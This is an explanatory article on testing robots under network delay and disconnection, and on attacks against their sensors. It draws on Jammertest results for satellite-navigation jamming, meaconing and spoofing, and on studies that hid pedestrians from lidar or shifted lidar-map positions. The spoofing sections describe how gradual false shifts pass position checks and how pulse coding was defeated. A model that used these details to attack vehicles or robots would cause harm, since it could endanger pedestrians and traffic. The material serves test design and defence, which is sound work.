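If an operator is driving a robot remotely at 1.5 metres per second and a stop command takes 0.5 seconds to take effect, the robot travels 0.75 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 1 metre per second squared adds another 1.1 metres. If the video also arrives 0.5 seconds late, the robot covers a further 0.75 metres before the operator sees an obstacle. The total is 2.6 metres, plus the distance the robot covers during the operator's reaction time.

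A practised operator can allow for a steady delay by sending commands early. Variation in delay, known as jitter, makes this much harder. If the delay in a stop command varies between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the stopping point of a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second varies by 0.9 metres, even if the average delay is 0.5 seconds.

Networks send data in small packets, some of which never arrive. Some systems resend lost packets, which turns loss into extra delay. In live video, a second copy would often arrive too late to use, so the picture breaks up instead.

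| Fault | Effect on a remotely driven robot | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Late stops and steering corrections | Overshoot, loss of speed |
| Jitter | Unpredictable response to commands | Spread of stopping points |
| Lost data | Missing commands, broken video | Wrong turns, missed obstacles |
| Too little bandwidth | Late or frozen video, even if commands arrive on time | Video delay and command delay separately |
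| Disconnection | No commands and no video | Time and distance to a safe state |

### How far away an operator can still drive

ASTM E2854, ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2021), measures radio range over open ground. The site is a flat, straight road or airstrip with no obstructions or metal objects within 50 metres of its centreline. The operator steers the robot around a 3-metre-radius circle, with its wheels or tracks on either side of the line. At four points the robot turns to face a bucket in the centre. The operator can see a whole ring inside the bucket only if the robot has stopped in the right place, and then must read gaps in five smaller rings, from 20 mm down to 0.5 mm wide. Turning the robot in four directions matters because its antenna may work well in one direction and badly in another.

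Testers begin near the distance at which control or video fails, then repeat the tasks 6 metres closer each time until the operator completes all of them. The robot's range is the distance at which this happens. Testers can also measure video delay by placing synchronised clocks beside the buckets and beside the operator's screen. The delay is the difference between the time on the clock beside the screen and the time on the clock visible in the video, and it can last several seconds.

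ASTM E2855, ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2012), adds an obstructing wall of six stacked shipping containers, 24 metres wide and 7 metres tall. The operator stands half the robot's line-of-sight range away from the wall. The robot first completes a set of tasks 100 metres in front of the wall, then drives behind the wall and attempts two more sets in its radio shadow. The score is the number of sets the robot completes there.

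A buyer needs the results of both tests because the operator's distance from the wall depends on the robot's range. The operator stands 200 metres from the wall for a robot with a 400-metre range, and 500 metres from it for one with a 1,000-metre range. If both robots score two, the one with the longer range has done considerably better.

### Adding delay and loss in measured steps

A range test shows where a link becomes unusable, but delay, data loss and falling bandwidth can all worsen together as the robot drives away. Link emulation separates these effects by using software on a wired part of the network to delay, discard or slow the data by set amounts. These conditions are far easier to repeat than a weak radio signal.

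Under F3243, testers should preferably try each fault on a stationary vehicle first, in case it causes unsafe movement. They check that the software produces the intended fault, run the task without the fault as a baseline, and then apply it at a set time or place. Whoever requests the test must state beforehand what the vehicle should do, and often the desired result is no noticeable change.

*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) used emulation with a physical robot that steers a guidewire, a thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels. Eight clinicians and eight engineering students made 480 attempts to reach arteries in a transparent model, under 15 network conditions. The table shows four of these conditions. Delays are one-way, and the mean times count each failed attempt as 150 seconds.

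| Network condition | Successes in 32 attempts | Errors per attempt | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 15 ms delay, 0.01% loss, 60 Mbps | 30 | 0.56 | 64 s |
| Delay raised to 300 ms | 30 | 0.84 | 73 s |
| Loss raised to 5% | 28 | 1.19 | 78 s |
| Combined: 250 ms delay, 20 ms jitter, 1% loss, 30 Mbps | 25 | 1.91 | 94 s |

Delay alone did not reduce the number of successes, and added jitter had no clear effect on completion time. The combined condition was the worst on every measure. It was significantly slower than two milder combinations, but not significantly slower than the reference after correction for multiple comparisons.

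All eight clinicians rated 5% loss unacceptable for the task, even though participants reached the target in 28 of 32 attempts.

Video transmission degraded once bandwidth fell to the encoder's target rate of 30 megabits per second. On a 40-megabit link, almost everything arrived. On a 30-megabit link, video took 87 milliseconds to arrive while commands took 17, and 4.5% of video packets were lost even though the researchers had set the loss to 0.01%. At 25 megabits, the video froze and nobody could finish the task, so the researchers excluded that condition from the study. Testers therefore need to measure the delay and loss that the robot experiences, as well as report the settings.

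Two participants could hear the robot's motors from the operator's seat and used the sound to judge how the robot was responding. A surgeon in another city would not hear the motors, so testers should block such cues.

People can partly compensate for delay by slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot remotely slowed down as the delay grew, and their speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. A program slows down only if its designers have built in that response. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) used an automatic lane-keeping program in 180 simulated runs. The program kept its lane reliably when camera images arrived less than 150 milliseconds late, but its completion rate collapsed once the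 delay passed a transition zone between 150 and 225 milliseconds.

Delay can also differ by direction. Over a real 4G network, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured about 100 milliseconds from the operator to the vehicle and 300 milliseconds back, so a tester who timed only the commands would have missed three quarters of the round-trip delay.

### Robots controlled by a remote model

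Large vision-language-action models are hard to run in real time on a robot's own computer, so some robots send camera images to a server and wait for movement commands. Network delay adds to the time the model takes to respond. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the model's response time, mainly in simulation. With objects moving at 0.1 metres per second, a response time of 100 milliseconds cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, but on another only from 86.5% to 74%.

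An object moving at 10 cm per second travels only 1 cm during a 100-millisecond response time, but the robot's information can be older than that. If the robot carries out five 50-millisecond movements for each image it sends, it acts on images that are 100 milliseconds old on average, even with an instant response. A 100-millisecond response time raises that average to 200. The robot also pauses while it waits, which disrupts tasks that need continuous motion. It can avoid the pauses by requesting new movements while it carries out earlier ones. If it does so as often as possible, the average age falls to 125 milliseconds, but it sends 3.5 times as many requests to the server.

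Another approach is to divide the model between the robot's site and the server. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) tested this on a real arm that had to put a toy bear in a box. Without added delay, the divided model and a comparison method called VLASH both succeeded in every trial. With one second of added round-trip delay, the divided model succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and VLASH in none. When the researchers moved the target during the reach at the same delay, the divided model succeeded in 7 trials and VLASH again in none.

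A robot can also keep a small model on board and call the server only when it predicts that it will fail. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) found in simulations that this raised the success rate by 11 to 22 percentage points over the small model alone and reduced server requests by 49 to 77% compared with constant server control. The reduction depends on robots getting into difficulty at different times.

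### Scoring a total loss

A disconnection test needs three scores, the first of which is the time the robot takes to detect that the link is lost. Many robots monitor a regular signal from the operator's station and treat the link as lost after several signals in a row fail to arrive. If the robot in the earlier example waits 2 seconds before braking, it travels 3 metres in that time and 4.1 metres in total before it stops.

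A robot that waits less time before braking when signals go missing will make more needless stops. Suppose the station sends ten signals a second and 5% go missing at random. A robot that brakes after three missing signals in a row will stop needlessly about every 14 minutes, while one that waits for five will do so about once in four days. The longer wait delays braking by only 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels another 30 cm. Real losses often come in bursts, however, so testers should use recordings of real links as well as random loss.

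Testers then compare the robot's fallback behaviour with the behaviour specified in advance. F3243 gives several examples of acceptable behaviour, including stopping until a person restarts the vehicle, stopping and resuming unaided, and changing route. The report should also record where the vehicle stopped, because even a prompt stop is a poor result if it blocks a fire exit. Testers should also cut communication in each direction separately, because a robot that still receives commands may not detect that its operator has lost the video.

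Data sent during a communication interruption may be lost, or may wait in a queue and arrive later. A robot that obeys a queued "drive forward" command ten seconds late could hit someone who has since stepped in front of it. To test reconnection, testers can send commands during the interruption, restore the link, and check that the robot discards the old commands and resumes operating only as specified.

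### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in the road for an answer.

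In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said some traffic signals had failed by noon but reported no notable problems at them for the first few hours. The shortage of help came later, when requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. City records suggest that some trouble started earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a Waymo car blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, but does not explain why the car had stopped.

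Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

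The role of connectivity is less clear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. But Waymo did not name connectivity as a cause in its published account or its filing, and the surge in requests shows that many cars could still reach the company. Poor connections may have lengthened some waits, but Waymo attributed the delays mainly to the backlog. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

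The backlog also affected emergency services. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold.

### Many robots asking for help at once

A test with one car at one dark signal would not have revealed that requests for remote help can back up. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long, but at 25 the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, even if every car and worker performs as they did in individual tests.

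Waiting cars can also block one another. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. A fleet test should therefore raise the rate of requests until waiting times become unacceptable, and record how many cars block traffic and how staff choose which to help. The test should also include calls from emergency services, which may surge at the same time. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

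San Francisco's agencies have asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. The plans would be tested in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in its cars' requests for help with dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so its cars there request help less often. If that information reaches the cars over the cellular network, an exercise would need to combine dark signals, a surge in requests and a failing network.

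## Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Outdoor robots also depend on radio signals from satellites. A robot usually detects when it loses its Wi-Fi link, but one that receives false satellite signals may drive to the wrong place without triggering its fallback behaviour.

### How a receiver works out where it is

Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the exact time. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and converts that time into a distance. Its own clock is less accurate than the atomic clocks on the satellites, and the clock error adds the same amount to every distance. For a satellite at position sᵢ, the measured distance is

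ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + cb

where x is the receiver's position, b its clock error and c the speed of light. The receiver has to find three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond in a single signal changes that satellite's distance by 300 metres.

The satellites are more than 20,000 km up, and their signals are weaker than thermal noise when they reach the ground (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*). A receiver can still find the signals because it has a copy of the code that each satellite repeats and searches the noise for it. A transmitter on the ground is thousands of times closer, so its signal can easily be stronger.

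Strong jamming adds so much noise that the receiver can no longer find the satellites' codes. Weaker jamming may let the receiver keep working but make its position less accurate. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded this effect during real jamming in eastern Estonia, according to *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), a post by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for resilient navigation.

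In meaconing, an antenna picks up genuine satellite signals and a transmitter rebroadcasts them from somewhere else. If the antenna is at position a and the rebroadcast adds a delay D, a receiver that locks on to it measures

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − a| + c(b + D)

The delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver treats it as part of its clock error and reports the antenna's position as its own. All the affected receivers in an area therefore report the same position, as described in *Jamming* by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). A moving robot would appear to stand still, although its wheel count would show it moving.

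Counterfeit signals give an attacker more freedom, because they can imitate any position, route or time. In *Jammertest*, Gerrard, Solend and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms. In incoherent spoofing, which is easier to detect, the false signals do not match those the receiver has been tracking, so a new set of satellites seems to appear. In coherent spoofing, the false signals line up with the genuine ones and seem to continue them with only a very slight shift.

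Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation messages so that receivers can check where the messages came from. A rebroadcast message still carries a valid signature, so this check alone may not expose meaconing. Jamming can also make the check fail, as it did for some satellites in the Estonian recordings, which contained no spoofing signals. A robot that treated every failed check as spoofing would have misdiagnosed the jamming, but it could not safely ignore failed checks either, because they can also be a sign of spoofing. Tests of authentication therefore need to include jamming.

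### Jammertest

Regulators reserve the satellite navigation bands for signals from space. Most countries allow transmissions in them from the ground only in very special circumstances, mainly military exercises, according to Gerrard and colleagues. A false signal sent to a robot in an outdoor test could also reach an aircraft or an ambulance.

Norway makes an exception and allows jamming and spoofing for one week each September on Andøya, an island about 300 km north of the Arctic Circle. Mountains shield the mainland from the signals, and the nearest neighbour to the west is about 1,000 km away. Norwegian authorities ran a pilot in 2021 and have held the full event, Jammertest, every year since 2022. The 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to the European Space Agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025).

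The event has four test areas. The main one, at the village of Bleik, has the strongest jamming, the meaconing and the most precise spoofing. In the second, staff arrange small jammers of the kind sold online in circles or mount them on drones. The third is a stretch of road where vehicles drive in convoy while equipment in or near one of the cars disrupts their navigation. The fourth is the local airport, where aeroplanes, drones and helicopters practise instrument approaches under jamming.

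A public Test Catalogue describes each test, and a public Transmission Plan gives its time and place. Afterwards, participants receive a log of any departures from the plan, so they can match their data to what the organisers transmitted. *JammerTest2023. Test Report*, by GPSPATRON, a maker of spoofing detectors, describes several such departures, including a jammer that stayed on for an extra 40 minutes, unscheduled jamming during a meaconing test, and a test that began 20 minutes early. A participant who relied on the plan could have attributed a failure to the wrong signal.

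Many companies return to check their fixes. In 2022, GPSPATRON found that some jamming set off false spoofing alarms, and it brought revised software the next year. The organisers add new scenarios to the catalogue from year to year, so a fair before-and-after comparison has to use a test they have repeated unchanged.

Aircraft have taken part in the tests in several years. In 2024, tracking screens showed a rescue helicopter making tight, overlapping turns that it never flew, according to the technology news site TechSpot. FFI's *The invisible war* reports that in 2025 a research helicopter from the Norwegian Air Ambulance Foundation carried equipment that recorded how its instruments responded to jamming. The foundation wants to develop a tool that warns pilots.

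At the September 2026 event, ESA engineers tested a drone and upgraded versions of monitoring stations they had first tried in the field a year earlier, according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026). They also tried a new Galileo service that encrypts the signals used for measuring distance, whereas the existing service authenticates only the message. On 16 September, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signals for two hours, and receivers on Andøya and in ESA's Dutch laboratory used them to calculate their positions. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) describes this as the first real-world positioning with the service, which still has to be validated in 2027.

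### What participants measured

A large position error can be less dangerous than a small one because it is easier to detect. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the 2024 event with an affordable receiver on a car roof. Spoofing moved the receiver's reported position by more than 250 km and its clock by five hours, and the receiver returned to normal soon after the spoofing ended. A simple speed check would reject that position, since no car can cover 250 km in an instant. A false shift of 5 metres would pass the same check and could put a delivery robot in the road.

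Receivers also respond differently to the same signal. FFI filmed four receivers during one spoofing test. One showed that it was heading out to sea, two showed positions on a mountain and in a marsh, and the fourth showed no movement.

*Jamming and spoofing detection performance at Jammertest 2025 in Andøya, Norway* (2025), by the receiver maker u-blox, compares the company's ZED-X20P with competitors' products. It reports that during a combined meaconing and spoofing test, the ZED-X20P had a maximum error of 10 metres and then stopped reporting a position, while one competitor's error reached 1,000 metres. For most ground robots, no position is better than a false one, because a missing position can trigger a fallback. But u-blox chose which results to show, and its receiver was running development software that was not yet on sale.

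The ZED-X20P also raised spoofing alarms in some tests that involved only jamming, while its position was still accurate. u-blox presents this as deliberate caution, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would have stopped needlessly in those tests. Kriezis and colleagues point out that manufacturers use different criteria for jamming alarms, so testers cannot compare receivers simply by counting them.

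In the jamming tests, u-blox measured apparent errors of up to 2 metres and attributed them to the reference system, which the interference had also degraded. This explanation is plausible, but it shows why testers need a reference that does not rely on satellite signals in the affected area, such as surveyed markers beside the road or an optical tracker.

GPSPATRON's report gives detection and recovery times for detectors designed to protect infrastructure. In most tests, the detectors registered an anomaly within a few seconds. Identifying it as spoofing took longer, averaging 13.4 seconds for incoherent attacks and 14 seconds for coherent ones. The incoherent average excludes an attack that began weakly and took 87 seconds to identify, although the company considers such attacks harmless until they grow stronger. The coherent average excludes an attack that manipulated time data and took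 three minutes to identify. Including it would raise that average to about 29 seconds.

After the spoofing ended, the detectors took 70 seconds on average to recover, and 214 seconds in the worst case, partly because of software faults. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 21 metres in 14 seconds and 105 metres in 70. It would need another source of position for all that time, or have to stop.

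Results varied widely between repeated runs. The detector took 20 seconds to identify one meaconing attack as spoofing and 73 seconds when the organisers repeated the test. In two other tests, a bug ended the spoofing alarm 12 to 14 minutes into the attack, while the false signals were still being transmitted, so a five-minute test would have missed the fault.

GPSPATRON chose to publish these problems. The organisers do not collect information about participants' vulnerabilities and rely on them to publish what they find, so a company can choose not to disclose that its product failed. Gerrard and colleagues also want survival at Jammertest to become a selling point, which would give companies a reason to publicise their successes.

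At Jammertest 2025, an autopilot and visual navigation system from UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía kept a drone stable and on its mission "in every scenario", according to Defense Advancement's *UAV flight control demonstrates resilience under electronic warfare at Jammertest 2025*. Tomas Levin, the head of Jammertest, told ESA that the goal is for "every receiver" to be "knocked out at some point". Both statements can be true if the drone flew on without satellite navigation. To judge the result, a buyer would need to know which tests from the Jammertest catalogue the drone flew, how far it strayed from its route and how often a pilot intervened.

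### Comparing satellites with other sensors

A robot has several ways to check a satellite position, each with its own errors.

| Source | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rotation | Error grows quickly with time |
| Wheel sensors | Distance rolled | Slipping wheels |
| Visual odometry | Movement of features between camera images | Darkness, fog, plain surfaces |
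| Landmarks or a map | Position relative to known objects | Few landmarks, outdated maps |

Inertial sensors can cover only short gaps in satellite positioning, because the robot must integrate acceleration twice to get distance. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 450 metres after five minutes. Errors in wheel and visual estimates usually grow with distance travelled instead, so they increase little while the robot is stopped.

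The robot predicts its position from these sensors and compares it with the satellite position. A common check raises an alarm when

|x_sat − x_pred| > k√(σ_sat² + σ_pred²)

where the two σ values are the expected errors of the satellite position and the prediction, and k sets how cautious the check is. With errors of 2 and 1.5 metres and k = 3, the limit is 7.5 metres. A sudden 50-metre jump exceeds it at once.

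A spoofer that shifts the satellite position gradually may never trigger a check that compares it with the robot's predicted position. Most robots use each accepted satellite position to correct the next prediction, so the prediction follows the false position and the difference stays small. A robot can guard against this by keeping a second estimate, such as one from wheel rotation, that satellite data never corrects. If the wheel estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, it can reveal shifts of more than about 2 metres after 100 metres, or about 20 metres after a kilometre. Detecting smaller shifts on long routes requires landmarks or a map.

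*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated a slowly growing false shift in position, which moved one drone 5.6 metres while its telemetry showed no displacement and its autopilot raised no alarm. When the false signal suddenly stopped, the autopilot's built-in check detected the jump. This autopilot would therefore have passed a test that used only a sudden shift. A simulated camera that recognised landmarks tracked the drift to within 4 to 7 cm, but became much less accurate beyond about 4 metres of drift, as the landmarks left its view.

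The same study simulated an attack that shifted the satellite positions of eight drones equally. Comparing the drones' positions barely revealed the attack, because their relative positions still matched. With landmark cameras on four of the drones, the software could estimate all eight positions to within 0.4 metres, while the satellite positions were off by 10.1 metres.

Errors are larger in real flights. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) reports trials of a drone that navigated without satellites by combining odometry with a height map. In five of the flights, the typical error was between 8 and 36 metres with odometry alone and between 5 and 13 metres with the map. The map reduced the error in four of these flights but raised it from 9 to 11 metres in the fifth. Over open fields, which have few distinctive heights, the drone relied mostly on odometry.

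Cross-checks can also raise false alarms. If a delivery robot's wheels spin on ice, the wheel count shows movement while the satellite signals correctly show none. Meaconing produces the same disagreement. Testers should therefore include slippery ground with genuine satellite signals and check whether the robot uses its inertial sensors or cameras to distinguish wheel slip from meaconing.

Extra sensors do not guarantee protection either. Marata and colleagues cite research in which, under certain assumptions, attackers could deceive a system that combined GPS with inertial sensors. A lidar map offers another position reference, but false laser echoes can cause errors there too.

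### Simulators, recordings and live signals

A laboratory simulator generates satellite signals and feeds them to the receiver through a cable, without broadcasting them. Testers know the true position exactly, can repeat an attack 30 times, and can change one variable at a time until the receiver fails. In the outdoor tests on Andøya, a participant may get only one or two runs of each test.

The cable bypasses the antenna, however. Some receivers combine several antennas to filter out interference by its direction, and Marata and colleagues rate this technique's performance as outstanding. A simple cable test cannot measure that protection. It also leaves out hills, buildings and the robot's own body, which can block signals. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) used phone data from the 2024 event and found that spoofing succeeded only some of the time,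 partly because of blocked signals. A robot can therefore seem to resist a live attack that hardly reached it, so testers should record the signals at the robot as well as its response.

Temperature also differs between the laboratory and the field. Kriezis and colleagues found that outdoor receivers measured less radio power on warm days than on cool nights, even without interference. They corrected for this using receiver temperatures from 7 to 52 °C. A jamming alarm calibrated in a laboratory could become less sensitive on a hot afternoon, and a receiver in a freezing robot might be below the corrected range.

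If a whole robot sits still on a bench while the simulated satellite signals describe a drive, its inertial sensors contradict those signals even before the attack begins. This makes the robot's cross-check between the two look more effective than it is. To avoid this, testers have to simulate matching inertial and wheel data, with realistic drift, or mount the robot on equipment that moves it.

Recordings allow laboratories to reproduce some field conditions. ESA recorded over 100 terabytes of data at the 2025 event and can replay it to new equipment. In September 2026, the Norwegian company Testnor began a two-year project to build a collection of well-documented recordings. But recorded signals do not change with the robot's movements. If a false position makes the robot turn left, the signals still follow the original route.

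Engineers can also simulate an attack during a real journey. In *A real/fast-time simulator for impact assessment of spoofing & jamming attacks* (2024), a computer aboard a light aircraft calculated how jamming and spoofing would affect the aircraft's satellite measurements, without transmitting anything. The equipment under test did not control the aircraft. This kept the flight safe, but it meant the test did not show how an autopilot would react to the false data.

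| Method | Main advantage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory simulator | Exact repetition, known true position | Terrain, real motion and, with a cable, the antenna |
| Replayed recording | Real interference, repeatable | Changes caused by the robot's own movements |
| Simulated attack during a real journey | Real motion, no transmission | Effects on the antenna, and sometimes on steering |
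| Live transmission | Whole robot, real terrain and antenna | Exact repetition, and freedom to test at any time |

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists the difficulty of validating detectors in real flight as one obstacle to using machine learning to detect spoofing. Testers could start in a simulator with many sudden and gradual shifts, then repeat the hardest cases in a live test. If the robot did worse in the live test, they could replay a recording from the site to the receiver through a cable. If the failure recurred, the cause would probably be the receiver or its software. Otherwise, it would probably be the antenna, the terrain or the robot's motion.

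## False signals aimed at lidar and cameras

A robot can check a doubtful satellite position against a lidar map, and many robots also rely on lidar or cameras to avoid obstacles. Light from an outside source can mislead both sensors. Electromagnetic interference can also mislead lidar, as in the PhantomLiDAR tests, but attacks with light have worked from much farther away.

### How outside light adds and removes objects

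A lidar pulse takes 200 nanoseconds to travel to an object 30 metres away and back. If a stronger pulse from another laser arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may report a point at 15 metres instead. Enough false points in the right directions look like a wall or a car. As with electromagnetic interference, the false pulses have to follow the lidar's scan to give the false object a stable shape.

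Recording the lidar's own pulses and sending them back is simpler, but it adds delay. The false object therefore cannot appear closer than the attacker, according to *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025).

Outside light can also hide a real object from a lidar. False pulses can shift the object's points so near or so far that the software ignores them. A rapid stream of pulses can instead swamp the real echoes, so that the lidar reports random distances where the object stands. Researchers usually call this second method spoofing too, but it is closer to jamming. It leaves a patch of scattered points that a robot could learn to recognise.

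In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors, without an attacking laser, to add objects to a lidar's view and remove others. A mirror can redirect a lidar's pulses to another object, which then seems to stand behind the mirror, or deflect them so that no echo returns. The team confirmed its optical model in physical experiments and showed that the effects could cause hazardous behaviour in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Polished lift doors could accidentally mislead a delivery robot in the same way, so mirrors belong in ordinary tests as well as security tests.

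Attackers change what a camera sees with printed patterns, projected images or strong light, since cameras send out no pulses to imitate. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review of 121 papers, describes how light projected beneath a drone can create false stationary features in the view of its downward-facing camera. The drone then drifts, especially indoors or close to the ground.

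### Randomised timing and coded pulses

Many newer lidars randomly vary when they fire. An attacker cannot predict the next pulse, so a false echo meant to appear at 15 metres appears at some other distance. If the firing time varies by 200 nanoseconds, the false points scatter over 30 metres instead of forming a wall. Randomised timing offers little protection against a rapid stream of pulses, which can swamp real echoes whenever they arrive.

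Some lidars also code their pulses. Makers keep the details secret, but Sato and colleagues found two models that send pulses in pairs and vary the interval between them. The lidar accepts only echoes with the matching interval, though a fast enough stream of false pulses can still match the interval by chance. A longer code would be harder to match, but the extra pulses could raise the laser's output enough to harm people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distant objects. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, not to resist attackers.

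### From the bench to 60 km/h

Sato and colleagues list eight earlier studies that tested physical attacks on lidars. Five used only stationary lidars, and none tested an attack on a vehicle controlled by a driving system. The highest speed tested was 5 km/h, and the longest distance was 15 metres.

The team began with coded lidars on a bench and counted how many points disappeared from an area large enough to contain a person or a car. The best earlier attack removed at most about 20% of the points on two models. A new attack removed all of them on one model and 96% on the other. The earlier attack defeated a third coded model, so a buyer cannot assume that pulse coding protects a lidar. Outdoors, a detection program missed a car parked 12 metres from a stationary lidar 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

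In the tests at speed, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a straight, flat private road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. Roadside equipment tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away and tried to hide the pedestrian from it. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured how often a detection program found the pedestrian. No self-driving system was in control, so the car drove past without reacting to the program's results.

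The table compares results at 60 km/h with the detection programs' ordinary misses. The two lidars used different detection programs.

| Distance to pedestrian | Uncoded lidar, missed without attack | Uncoded lidar, missed under attack | Coded lidar, missed without attack | Coded lidar, missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
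| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The study's main result, an attack success rate of at least 96%, applies to the uncoded lidar at distances of 20 metres or more. The researchers chose that limit because a car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h. A half-second delay before braking adds another 8 metres, so a car would have to detect the pedestrian from about 28 metres, a distance at which the attack still worked.

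Results for the coded lidar show why attack tests need a baseline. Sato and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell to 50% at 20 to 30 metres, and attribute the drop to their equipment occasionally failing to register the lidar's pulses. But the program missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack, so the data show no effect there. The attack had a clear effect only beyond 30 metres. Within 10 metres, the program missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without it, which suggests that the runs differed in other ways.

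The percentages also come from many similar scans in a few runs. Success did not clearly depend on speed, so each lidar's results amount to about 24 independent trials at most.

The team also added a false wall in front of a moving car in a test with an older lidar that had a predictable scan. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h and the wall was 20 to 30 metres away, the lidar recorded an average of about 1,000 false points. The test did not include a system that could brake in response.

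### A complete driving system

Sato and colleagues then attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it at 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

These tests show a physical consequence, which the high-speed runs could not. However, they used the older lidar and a simple program that groups nearby lidar points into objects. The team kept speeds low because of the size of the site and the risk of damage. None of the tests combined a newer lidar, road speed and a complete driving system.

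Sato and colleagues expect the same consequences at higher speeds but acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences. Before publication, they informed five lidar suppliers and eight self-driving companies, and one carmaker asked for more time to investigate.

### False positions on a lidar map

Many robots find their position by matching each lidar scan to a map or to earlier scans. The software shifts and rotates the new scan until it finds the best fit. A scan of a long, plain wall gives the robot's distance from the wall but not its position along it. The software may depend on a few corners or pillars to work out that position, and if false points replace them in the scan, the wrong position may fit best.

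A robot whose position estimate is wrong may still avoid the obstacles it detects. But the edge of a loading dock or a no-entry area may be marked only on its map, and the robot will misjudge how close it is to either. Indoors, it usually has no satellite signal to check its position against.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, attacked a ground vehicle outdoors and measured the errors in three widely used localisation programs.

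| Program | Error with real points removed | Error with false points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 metres therefore applies only to removal. The paper cites an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres would take a car to the edge of its lane on a local road, and even the smallest error in the table is far larger. However, the programs used only lidar, and the researchers limited its range to 50 metres so that some parts of the course would be more vulnerable than others.

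In the team's simulations, removal attacks from random places caused an average error of 1.1 metres, compared with 14.1 metres from a place chosen for its vulnerability. A tester who chose sites at random could wrongly conclude that a robot was almost immune. The researchers suggest that operators use the same vulnerability score to find places where a robot needs other sensors.

The simulations also predicted that adding points would do more harm than removing them, but the physical test showed the opposite. Nagata and colleagues think this happened because their equipment could add points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

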